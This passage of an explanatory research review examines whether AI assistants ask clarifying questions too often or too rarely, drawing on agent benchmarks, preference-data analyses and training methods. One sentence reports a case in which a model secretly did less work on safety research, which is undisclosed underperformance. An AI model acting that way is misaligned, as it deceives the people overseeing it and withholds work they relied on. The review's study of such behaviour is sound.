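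$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

Criticality and guessability are each 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is high if the wrong value would make the task fail, and guessability is high if the agent could work out the right one. The required name of an output file scores 1, because the agent can't guess it and the task fails if the name is wrong. An input file that the agent could find by looking through the folder scores 0.5.

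The researchers removed details in three ways. For example, one task asks for a spreadsheet's header cells in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. They could delete the colour, make it vague ("a specific shade of blue") or make it generic ("an appropriate color"). In a trial with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent did worst on the vague versions, succeeding within three attempts on 19% of them, compared with 28% of the generic versions and 30% of those with deletions. The researchers suggest that an agent may notice that a detail is missing, whereas a phrase such as "the file" leads it to pick a file confidently.

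They tested whether each removed detail mattered by running agents on each version several times. They classed the missing detail as critical if the agents always failed, benign if the agents always succeeded, and divergent if the results varied. They also discarded versions that had turned into a different but valid task. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

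The final test has 285 tasks, all made by deleting information from the original instructions. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew those instructions. The table shows how often they asked, and how many of the tool-use tasks they solved within three attempts, without and with the chance to ask.

| Model | Asked, tool use | Asked, office work | Asked, code repair | Tool-use tasks solved |
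|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – | 47% → 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 39% → 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 46% → 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 44% → 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 42% → 74% |

These rates are weak evidence of how often agents ask unprompted, because the instructions warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 asked the most by far. On code repair, asking raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing, though it had started higher, at 79%. On office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and gained only 6.5 percentage points.

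The judge model described earlier flagged questions that were redundant, unnecessary or too burdensome, applying the last label only when an agent had asked at least three. Among runs with at least one question, it found over-asking in 38% for GPT-5.2, 22% for Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Opus 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It found under-asking in 21% to 31%, depending on the model, and every model except GPT-5.2 under-asked more often than it over-asked. The judge also faulted the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of these runs, mostly for putting several in one message. That seems harsh, since someone who has to type each reply may prefer to answer all the questions at once.

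Agents asked fewer questions when they believed the user was busy. Across 300 runs of the tool-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when the prompt described a busy executive, 186 with the ordinary prompt, and 266 when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer. Questions raised its average partial-progress score by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points respectively. The 62 extra questions under the ordinary prompt therefore added 6.6 points, and the 80 more under the supervisor prompt added only 2.3.

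### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Tests like these rely on invented gaps and simulated users, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on real use of Claude Code. It reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that the difference grows as tasks get harder. On the most complex goals, according to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

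Clarifying vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13% of Claude's stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude stopped more often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%). It also stopped to ask for missing passwords or other access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

People's reasons for interrupting suggest that Claude also sometimes asks too little. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected something. A well-timed question might have prevented some of these, although Claude can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

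The comparison between stops and interruptions is a weak measure of over-asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying sessions to check them. Experienced users also interrupt more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. But the data show that a widely used agent asks fairly often, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

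### Which causes a question could cure

Users who don't get the work they asked for often can't tell why. The causes need different remedies, and a clarifying question is the wrong remedy for most of them.

Sometimes the job is too big for the model to read or write in one go, as it was for the June version of GPT-4 on more than a quarter of Gauthier's tasks. Asking the user for details would not raise that limit. The model can still do the first part, tell the user where it stopped, and continue in the next message.

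A model may also wrongly believe that it lacks a tool. Fortune (2024) described a case in which ChatGPT told a user that it couldn't browse the internet beyond its 2023 update, but seemed to accept that it could when the user typed "yes you can". Asking the user might fix this if they happen to know what the model can do, but trying the tool is quicker. If the model really does lack access, for example because it needs a password, it has to ask.

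Learned brevity is harder to prove. Training may teach a model to prefer short answers, or to copy programmers who write "the rest stays the same" when explaining a change to each other. OpenAI never confirmed that this caused the 2023 complaints. Still, GPT-4 Turbo left fewer placeholders when only the format changed, so it was able to write at least some of the code it had been skipping. Further training or a prompt instruction to finish what it starts could address this directly, whereas asking "Would you like the full version?" only makes the user repeat the request.

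A model may also be reluctant to do the work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done less work on some safety research without disclosing it. A reluctant model should refuse openly or state what it has left out, rather than ask a clarifying question that disguises the reason for the delay.

Missing information is the cause of unfinished work that questions can fix most directly. On LHAW's tool-use tasks with a critical detail removed, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time without asking and 70% when it could ask. It had solved all of them with complete instructions, so questions reversed most of the drop in success.

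A model can leave a gap in a piece of work because it lacks information or because it is keeping its answer short. Suppose it writes the opening of a boss's leaving speech and then "[add two or three funny stories here]". It may have left the space because it doesn't know any stories about her, in which case it should have asked for some. The user can check this by sending two stories. If the next draft still has a placeholder where they should go, a lack of stories wasn't the reason for the gap.

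## Whether human preference data rewards or penalises questions

In published preference data, labellers tend to prefer responses that answer the request over ones that only ask questions, though they often like a question that comes with useful advice. The preference for answers is usually small, but training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

### How training magnifies a preference

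In the standard set-up, the difference between a reward model's scores, $r$, determines the probability that a labeller prefers response $a$ to response $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Suppose labellers compare a draft of the boss's leaving speech with a question about why she is leaving, and 70% choose the draft. The reward model fits these choices best when the draft's score is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than the question's.

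The developer then trains the chat model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to request $x$, the best possible result of this training is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two responses, so training multiplies the odds of a draft over a question by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. DPO aims for the same result.

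If the starting model asks a question 20% of the time, the odds of a draft are 4 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies those odds by 7/3, and the share of questions falls to about 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 4,800, and the model asks a question roughly once in 19,000 responses. The same arithmetic works in the other direction, as the table shows for the same starting model.

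| What labellers choose | Questions after training, $\beta = 1$ | Questions after training, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The draft, 70% of the time | 9.7% | 0.005% |
| The draft, 52% of the time | 18.8% | 10.1% |
| The question, 52% of the time | 21.3% | 35.8% |
| The question, 70% of the time | 36.8% | 99.9% |

A 52% preference for drafts with a weak penalty cuts questions about as much as a 70% preference with a strong penalty. Real training follows this pattern less neatly because developers stop before reaching the best possible result, and because drafts and questions vary in quality, so their scores overlap.

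A reward model can also apply a preference to the wrong requests. Suppose one request in five is vague, and labellers choose the question over the draft for 60% of the vague requests but choose the draft for 80% of the clear ones. The draft then wins 72% of all comparisons. A reward model that can tell vague requests from clear ones will learn both preferences, but one that can't will penalise questions even on vague requests, where labellers usually preferred them.

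Training has overshot towards caution when researchers wrote the rewards by hand. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was wrong with them. When declining an answerable question carried no penalty, the model declined many more of them, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a reward that gives up to 1 point for a well-aimed question and deducts 2 for answering too early. The full 3-point gap would multiply the odds of asking by about 20 in the formula above, with $\beta = 1$.

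### Training experiments from 2023

Shaikh and colleagues tested whether preference training discourages grounding acts, which are things speakers say to build shared understanding. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model read the preceding conversation and wrote its own message instead. GPT-4 then labelled each message as clarifying, following up, acknowledging ("I see") or none of these.

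They report that models were 77.5% less likely than people to produce a grounding act. That figure averages three reductions for one model, GPT-3.5: 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifications. Averaging the rates they list for each kind of conversation gives about 73%, so the reported figure is roughly right, but the gap varies widely. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 followed up in 11.6% of messages and the teachers in 12.0%. In the other two settings, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification. Part of the overall gap comes from acknowledgements, which aren't questions.

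A model could ask questions as often as people do but at the wrong moments. To check for this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 0.11 for follow-ups and 0.002 for clarifications. Agreement between two human counsellors who continued the same support conversations was 0.36 for follow-ups and 0.48 for clarifications, though the second figure is based on only four clarifications.

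GPT-3.5's training is not public, so the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations, then used DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs. They saved ten versions during each stage and had each one write the supporter's messages. Agreement with people showed no trend during fine-tuning but fell as DPO went on, with correlations between training time and agreement of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications.

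UltraFeedback's preferences came from a model, so Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. Some of these models were trained with DPO and others with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that relies on a reward model. The table shows the share of supporter messages containing each act, before and after preference training.

| Model and training | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
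|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO on UltraFeedback | 20.0% → 16.0% | 12.1% → 19.1% | 0.5% → 0.9% |
| Llama, DPO on human feedback | 15.2% → 11.2% | 16.7% → 16.1% | 2.2% → 2.1% |
| Llama, PPO on human feedback | 15.2% → 12.1% | 16.7% → 14.1% | 2.2% → 2.6% |

The researchers conclude that preference training reduces grounding acts whatever the model or algorithm. Their figures support this for follow-ups, which fell by 20% to 26%, but not for clarifications, which rose in two of the three comparisons. Each model wrote only about 1,100 supporter messages, so the drop in clarifications from 2.2% to 2.1% is one or two messages, and the rise from 0.5% to 0.9% is about five. Mistral's total across all three acts rose from 33% to 36% because it acknowledged so much more.

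The drop in follow-ups is still relevant to requests like the leaving speech, because a question about tone counts as a follow-up under the "O.K." test. But Shaikh and colleagues didn't test requests for a piece of work, and people who want a document want something different from a chat than people in distress do.

### Questions in UltraFeedback

Shaikh and colleagues also looked for a cause in the preference data. They found a question in 13.77% of UltraFeedback's preferred responses and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones, and concluded that the dataset signals that asking is unwelcome.

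They also give 18.35% as the share for the whole dataset, which can't be right if it covers all responses, because the overall share would have to lie between the other two. The comparison is probably still sound, because their chi-squared statistic of 484 is what those two shares would produce with about 62,000 pairs, roughly the number in UltraFeedback.

When only one response in a pair contained a question, that response won at most 43% of the time. By a rough estimate, this implies a score gap of at least 0.29 against questions. A gap of 0.29 would cut a 20% share of questions to 1.4% at $\beta = 0.1$. Mistral's follow-up questions fell by only a fifth after DPO on this data, so the dataset's preference against questions had a weak effect on the model, at least in support conversations.

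One reason may be that the researchers counted any question in the response, including rhetorical questions, questions in story dialogue, quizzes the user had asked for and offers such as "Would you like more tips?" A weak model's rambling answer might contain more of these and lose for other reasons. The count therefore shows that responses containing questions lose more often, but not that responses with clarifying questions do.

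### Why labellers might undervalue a question

Zhang and colleagues also suspect that models ask too few questions because labellers judge only the next response. A labeller sees that a question leaves the request unanswered, but doesn't see the better answer it could lead to.

In the earlier example, asking about the boss takes two minutes of the user's time, while guessing wastes three on average. A labeller who reads only the next response sees the two minutes the question takes but not the three that guessing wastes, because those come later, when the user discovers that the boss isn't retiring.

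Herlihy and colleagues express the same idea by comparing what training should maximise with what it does maximise. Let $\theta$ be the user's goal, $q$ the request, $a$ a response, $C$ the whole conversation and $U$ the benefit to the user. In slightly simplified notation, the best way for a model to respond is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta, q \,\sim\, \text{users}} \; \mathbb{E}_{C \sim \pi}\,[\,U(\theta, C)\,]$$

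while standard preference training aims for

$$\pi^{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta, q \,\sim\, \text{labellers}} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[\,U(\theta, q, a)\,]$$

The second formula scores one response instead of a whole conversation. It also uses the labeller's idea of the goal instead of the user's, and a labeller may assume a retirement party just as the model did. Collecting labels after the user has replied would address the first difference but not necessarily the second.

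Zhang and colleagues introduce this explanation with "We speculate", and Herlihy and colleagues write that they "conjecture" it. Herlihy and colleagues then show that GPT-4 usually answers or hedges when a request is vague, and that asking for details would often serve simulated users better. They didn't vary how the training data was labelled, so their results don't show why GPT-4 behaves this way. *Knowing but Not Showing* also attributes the lack of questions to current reward signals without measuring any.

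Labellers who prefer drafts may also be right most of the time. In a sample of 600 users' requests to an open-source assistant, Herlihy and colleagues' classifier marked just over 23% as critically underspecified. It marked the rest as requests a model could answer to a high quality without more details. A general preference for answers would suit those requests, and would be a mistake only if labellers or the reward model also applied it to the critically underspecified ones.

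### Questions in human preference data

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what labellers chose. It analyses seven preference datasets, excluding mathematics, coding and other requests with objectively correct answers, which leaves mostly requests for advice, opinion and writing.

They didn't decide in advance which traits to look for. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one response's list from the other's. They then trained a network called a sparse autoencoder to break each difference down into a few recurring features, about four per pair out of a possible 32. GPT-5 looked at examples and described each feature in a phrase, such as "uses emojis", and a smaller model checked the descriptions against other pairs. Finally, they estimated how each feature related to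 the labellers' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + w_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more response A shows feature $j$ than response B does, $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths, and $\alpha$, $w_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the data. The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, where a change of 10 points means that a response with the feature beats one without it about 55% of the time.

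One of the seven datasets is HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022 and many researchers have since used for training. Crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The dataset is a good place to check whether people prefer replies that ask questions, because the workers were having real conversations and knew what they wanted. The table lists the features related to asking questions.

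| What the response does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a generic closing question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 points | 9% |
| Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| Includes specifics, such as targeted clarifying questions, suggestions or resources | +6 | 5% |
| Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 | 10% |
| Asks the user "why" | +4 | 8% |
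| Asks for clarification instead of giving substantive advice | +3 | 9% |
| Asks for clarification when the user's question is unclear | 0 | 13% |

The second and sixth rows seem to contradict each other, but the sixth effect appears not to be statistically reliable. Movva and colleagues say these labellers consistently disliked clarifying questions, which is a fair reading of the second row, but the labellers also liked several kinds of question. They preferred advice to a question asked instead, and they disliked vague invitations to say more. But they liked polite questions at the end and targeted questions, at least when the latter were grouped with suggestions and resources.

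An effect of 7 points means direct advice beat a question about 53.5% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, even that small a preference would reduce the share of questions from 20% to about 6%.

The other datasets don't agree on questions either:

- In PRISM, where people from many countries discussed mostly controversial subjects, responses that asked a follow-up question lost 5 points.
- On Reddit, where the responses are people's comments, concise advice that didn't ask for clarification gained 31 points. But comments that asked no follow-up question lost 9.
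- On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, answering without clarifying questions lost 3 points and asking them (or giving caveats) first lost 4. Effects this small and contradictory suggest no real preference.
- In the preference data for Tülu 3, responses that asked for clarification when information was missing gained 4 points.

The Tülu 3 result fits this question best, because its description specifies that something was missing. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's data had no effect. The large Reddit effect combines being concise, being direct and not asking questions, so we can't tell how much not asking mattered.

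Movva and colleagues analysed the responses without the requests, so their method cannot distinguish a question about a vague request from the same question about a clear one. If labellers welcomed the first and disliked the second, the result would fall somewhere in between. The researchers left out the requests because including them made little difference to their predictions on average, although in Anthropic's data, taking account of how responses related to requests did improve predictions somewhat.

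Movva and colleagues adjust for length, so their results probably favour questions more than a reward model would. Labellers generally prefer longer responses, and a question about the boss is much shorter than a speech. The adjustment removes this disadvantage, but a reward model trained on the raw choices would learn it.

### Questions at the end of a response

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured 40 traits in preference data, including whether a response "ends with a follow-up question". For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which response showed the trait more, or whether it applied to neither. They then counted how often labellers had chosen that response. Their measure, strength, works out as

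$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

for responses that show the trait more. A strength of 0.05 means five more wins than losses in every 100 pairs, including pairs where the trait didn't apply.

Labellers cared much less about whether a response ended with a follow-up question than about its length. Ending with a follow-up question had a strength of −0.03 on Chatbot Arena, +0.02 in MultiPref (a dataset with both expert and non-expert labellers) and +0.04 in PRISM, compared with +0.16, +0.34 and +0.26 for being more verbose.

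In the PRISM data, Findeis and colleagues found that follow-up questions helped slightly, while Movva and colleagues found that they hurt slightly. The two studies may have counted different questions, since one looked only at how responses ended. Length could also explain the difference. Findeis and colleagues didn't adjust for it, so long, full answers that ended with a question may have won because they were long.

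In MultiPref, the preference for verbosity also varied with who labelled the data. Its strength was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's labels. A question without a draft is short, so training on another model's labels may discourage it more than training on experts' labels. The difference is modest, and Findeis and colleagues didn't test such questions separately.

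### Reasons training might favour questions

Anthropic's data offers some support for the view that training rewards questions, but it fits complaints about too many questions better than complaints about missing drafts. Closing questions and some follow-ups won slightly more often, so a model trained on the data might learn to end with "Anything else?" and to ask people why they want something. It would have less reason to ask five questions instead of writing a speech, because direct advice beat clarifying questions.

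Labellers might also punish a wrong guess more than a delay, since they seem to value accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues found a preference of strength +0.11 for responses that the annotating model judged more factually correct. But visitors also preferred more confident statements (+0.10) and disliked responses that acknowledged limitations (−0.05) or had an avoidant tone (−0.07). In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly carried a 14-point penalty, twice the penalty for asking for clarification instead of giving advice.

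*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of what labellers look at as they choose, includes a pair in which the labeller preferred a confident but odd response to a tentative one with better suggestions. The user had asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. The rejected response offered something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix as a guess at what the user was looking for. The chosen one said that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in beef patties, then mentioned mayonnaise's use as a weapon. One pair proves little, but the rejected response also had no question mark, so a search for question marks would have missed it.

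Labellers who dislike wrong guesses would encourage questions mainly where they could spot the guess, either because they had written the requests themselves or because a developer had told them to mark down invented details. A developer could give that instruction without publishing it, so the public datasets can't rule out this effect in a commercial model.

Companies may also train on signals from their products, such as ratings or how long people keep chatting. Rewarding longer conversations would encourage anything that gets a reply, whether or not the reply improved the work, including questions and offers at the end of a response at least as much as clarifying questions.

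Findeis and colleagues' measurements of recent models are barely compatible with this. They sent 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena to ten models and compared each response with GPT-4o's. GPT-5-Chat ended with a follow-up question more often than GPT-4o did (strength +0.46), as did Claude Opus 4.7 (+0.23), GPT-5.3-Chat (+0.16) and GPT-5.1-Chat (+0.07). Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often (−0.10). A second annotating model gave similar results for most of them.

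In the public data, labellers are almost indifferent to final questions, which does little to explain why GPT-5-Chat asks so many. A small preference could still have this effect if training only weakly penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. OpenAI may also have wanted a more conversational style, written example responses that ended with questions, or used private preference data. The figures don't show whether the cause is one of these or a reward for longer conversations. They also count questions at the end of any response, including those that have already completed the request.

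### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compares a reward model's scores for a question and a draft written in response to the same vague request. Shaikh et al. trained models on preference data but tested them on support conversations. Movva et al. and Findeis et al. studied labels from comparisons that people had made for other purposes. None of the later studies repeats the 2023 training experiment on a current model.

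The low rates of asking in recent tests don't show whether human preference data rewards or penalises questions. A model may rarely ask because preference training discouraged it, or because its fine-tuning examples contained few questions. If a model starts with questions in 1% of its responses, training it on the preferences of labellers who choose the question 70% of the time would raise that to only 2.3% at $\beta = 1$.

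A direct test could use public reward models and a few hundred requests, each in a vague version and a complete one. Researchers would use the models to score four responses to each version: a well-aimed question, a generic question, a draft, and a draft that states its main assumption and asks about it. They would also need drafts of different lengths, to check whether any lower scores for questions are due to their being shorter.

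The most informative result would be how the score gap between the well-aimed question and the draft differs between the complete and vague requests. If the question scores far below the draft on both, the reward model penalises asking even when the user left out something critical. If the question scores higher only on the vague request, the reward model already distinguishes needed questions from needless ones. If it scores higher on both, the users who blame preference training for constant questions are right about that reward model.

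People would also have to label the same pairs, with some labelling before the user replies and others after seeing the finished speech. Without their labels, a low score for the question could reflect either what labellers wanted or a mistake the reward model made in learning it. Testing the chat model before and after preference training would show whether the gap in scores changes how often it asks questions.

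## Training methods that teach a model when to ask

In standard preference data, a labeller judges a clarifying question before anyone has answered it. Since 2024, several research groups have continued the conversation instead, usually with a simulated user, and scored the question by what happens next. Models trained this way ask more and better questions, but they are still poor at answering clear requests without asking questions first. Most of the evidence comes from small models and simulated users who answer almost every question.

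### Labelling after the user has replied

In the double-turn labelling that Zhang and colleagues propose, a labeller answers the model's question, reads the answer the model then gives, and only then says which response was best. They designed the method for people but tested it with simulated users:

1. The model writes six candidate questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. The researchers take the different answers that human annotators accepted for the request, and create one simulated user who wants each answer.
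3. Every simulated user replies to every candidate question.
4. The model gives a final answer to each reply.
5. A question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies as it stands.
6. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer wins.

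DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?", one meaning the 1982 version, another the 1999 version and the third the 2014 version. The model knows who starred in the 1982 and 2014 versions but not in the 1999 one.

| Response | 1982 user | 1999 user | 2014 user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aileen Quinn" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |
| "Which version do you mean?" | Right | Wrong | Right | 2/3 |
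| "Do you mean the orphan in the musical?" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |

All three users say yes to the last question, about the orphan, so their replies add no information and the model names Aileen Quinn each time. The labels rank the question about versions first. The direct answer and the question about the orphan tie, and the tie-break puts the direct answer second. If the model had been able to name only the 1982 cast, the question about versions would also have tied with the direct answer and ranked below it. The method therefore discourages a model from asking when it couldn't use the reply.

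Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured F1, which here compares a model's answers with the full set of accepted ones. Training on double-turn labels gave scores of 32.8 to 36.5 out of 100, which is 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than using an ordinary reward model trained on single responses.

Every model in that comparison always asked a question, and the ordinary reward model only compared one question with another. The result therefore shows that double-turn labels are better for choosing among questions, but it doesn't test the researchers' suspicion that single-turn labels favour answers over questions.

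Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer, and reported a 3-point improvement over existing methods in judging when to ask. The detailed results are less impressive. The version based on Llama 2 asked about 56% of the time. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. A separate model trained only to decide whether to ask reached 59.0%. The Llama 2 version beat random choice by more on a measure that also considers whether its direct answer would have been right, scoring 61.9% against 55.4%.

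The test questions all had answers a few words long, and the model could ask only once. A leaving speech has no list of accepted answers, so someone would need another way to decide whether each user got what they wanted.

### Pairing the right move with the wrong one

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) build each preference pair around the choice between asking and answering. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, starts from conversations labelled with the right choice. If that choice is to ask, the preferred response is the question from the original conversation and the rejected one is a direct answer written by another model. If it is to answer, the rejected response is a needless question.

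The model also writes its own response to each request during training. If it makes the wrong move, its response becomes the rejected one. If it makes the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers. The whole exchange becomes the preferred response if the answer is good enough, and the rejected one if it isn't.

In one test conversation, a user asked for a company's total liabilities without giving a year, though the financial table covered both 2018 and 2019. A model fine-tuned on example conversations answered $909, the 2019 figure. The model trained with the new method asked which year, was told 2018, and answered $1,305.

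Chen and colleagues used three kinds of task and as few as 50 training conversations. The table below shows results for questions about financial tables. The first column gives a score for choosing correctly between asking and answering, with both counted equally. The second gives the quality of the final answers when the model had asked something first.

| Training of Zephyr 7B | Right move, 50 conversations | Answers after asking, 50 conversations | Right move, 250 conversations |
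|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 69.0 | 43.5 | 86.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 35.6 | 87.7 |
| Action-based pairs | 82.2 | 57.2 | 89.6 |

The advantage was large with 50 conversations and small with 250. On database queries, all three methods chose correctly between asking and answering at least 99.8% of the time with 250 conversations. On questions about reading passages, where few requests were ambiguous, the new method scored 53.3 on this choice. A model that never asked would have scored about 47.

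The contrast between moves seems to matter. When the researchers assigned the preferred and rejected moves at random, the score with 50 conversations fell from 82.2 to 63.2. Continuing the conversation mainly affected how the model used the reply. Without the continuation, the quality of answers after a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1.

The method depends on correct labels for when the model should ask. Chen and colleagues warn that noisy labels could teach a model to ask needless questions. Two sensible labellers might well disagree about a request like the leaving speech.

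### Rewarding the effect on later turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, don't need labels for the right move. For each possible response, they simulate how the conversation might continue and score the conversation as a whole. In simplified form, the reward is

$$R = S - \min(\lambda n,\, 1) + E$$

where $S$ measures success at the task, $n$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, $\lambda$ sets the cost of each token, and $E$ is a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. The response gets the average reward over several simulated continuations. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computing cost.

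One of their examples compares this reward with a judgement of the response alone. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response supplies code that also lowercases everything and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A judge rating helpfulness preferred the code because it looked more complete. The forward-looking reward was much higher for the questions, which led to code that passed every test. This is only one example, but it shows the effect that critics of single-turn labels describe.

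Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to work with a simulated user on writing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. The table compares their most interactive version with the original model and with the original model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
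| Code tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per document conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

The gains are modest in absolute terms, but the trained model achieved them with shorter conversations. In a study of 201 people writing blog posts, stories or personal statements, it also raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This is some of the most relevant evidence for requests like the speech, because the task was to produce a piece of writing. However, participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study provides little evidence about people who want a draft in one turn.

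### Paying for questions that don't help

A reward for asking can teach a model to ask questions even when they don't help the user. *CollabLLM*'s engagement rating carries some of this risk, since a conversation can be engaging without getting the work done. Its penalty for token use and its reward for task success both counter this risk.

To discourage useless questions, *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives a bonus for good clarification only when the final answer is right. A bonus of this kind also has to depend on whether the question was needed. Otherwise, a model that already knows the answer can get a higher reward by asking something first.

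Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, pay for information instead. After the user replies, the model writes its next message. The method then calculates how likely that same message would have been if the reply had said only "No information found." If the message has $m$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_m$, the reward for the question is

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid \text{reply}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid \text{no reply})\Big]$$

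where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5 with the reply and 0.25 without it, the reward would be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the reply made no difference, the reward would be 0.

This formula measures how much the user's reply changed the model's next message, not whether it made that message better. "Could you tell me more?" might draw a long story that changes everything the model writes next without supplying the fact it needed. Kong and colleagues therefore combine the reward with a score for completing the task. They train on groups of five attempts at each task and use what they call a gate to adjust how much the information reward counts. It counts most when all five attempts get the same task score, because the model can't learn anything from that score, and it counts less the more the scores differ.

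A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.455 across three sets of tests after training with the full method, compared with 0.267 before training and 0.410 with the best competing training method. Training with only the reward for information gave an average of 0.312, so learning to gather information did little by itself to help the model complete tasks.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the reward was going to generic questions. They compared targeted questions about a missing detail, such as an order number, with generic ones, such as "How can I help you today?"

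| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of rewarded turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top 10% | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more reward than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. The gate largely fixed this, although a generic question still earned more than half as much reward as a targeted one. The distinction between generic and targeted questions also suits customer service better than writing. "Could you tell me about her?" would probably count as generic, yet it may be the best question to ask when helping someone write about a departing boss.

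Another weakness of *InfoPO* is that it calculates the reward with the model it is training, so the reward for the same reply can change as the model does. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), who point this out in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead use a frozen copy to measure how much the reply raises the probability of the known correct answer. This comes closer to rewarding improvement, but it works only for tasks that have such an answer.

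### Asking what matters and what users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), whose study of software tasks supplied the earlier example about the cache manager, trained a model called CLARITI to ask questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Running the agent after every set of questions would have made training far too slow, so they reward the questions themselves. The reward is the average of four scores:

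$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}})$$

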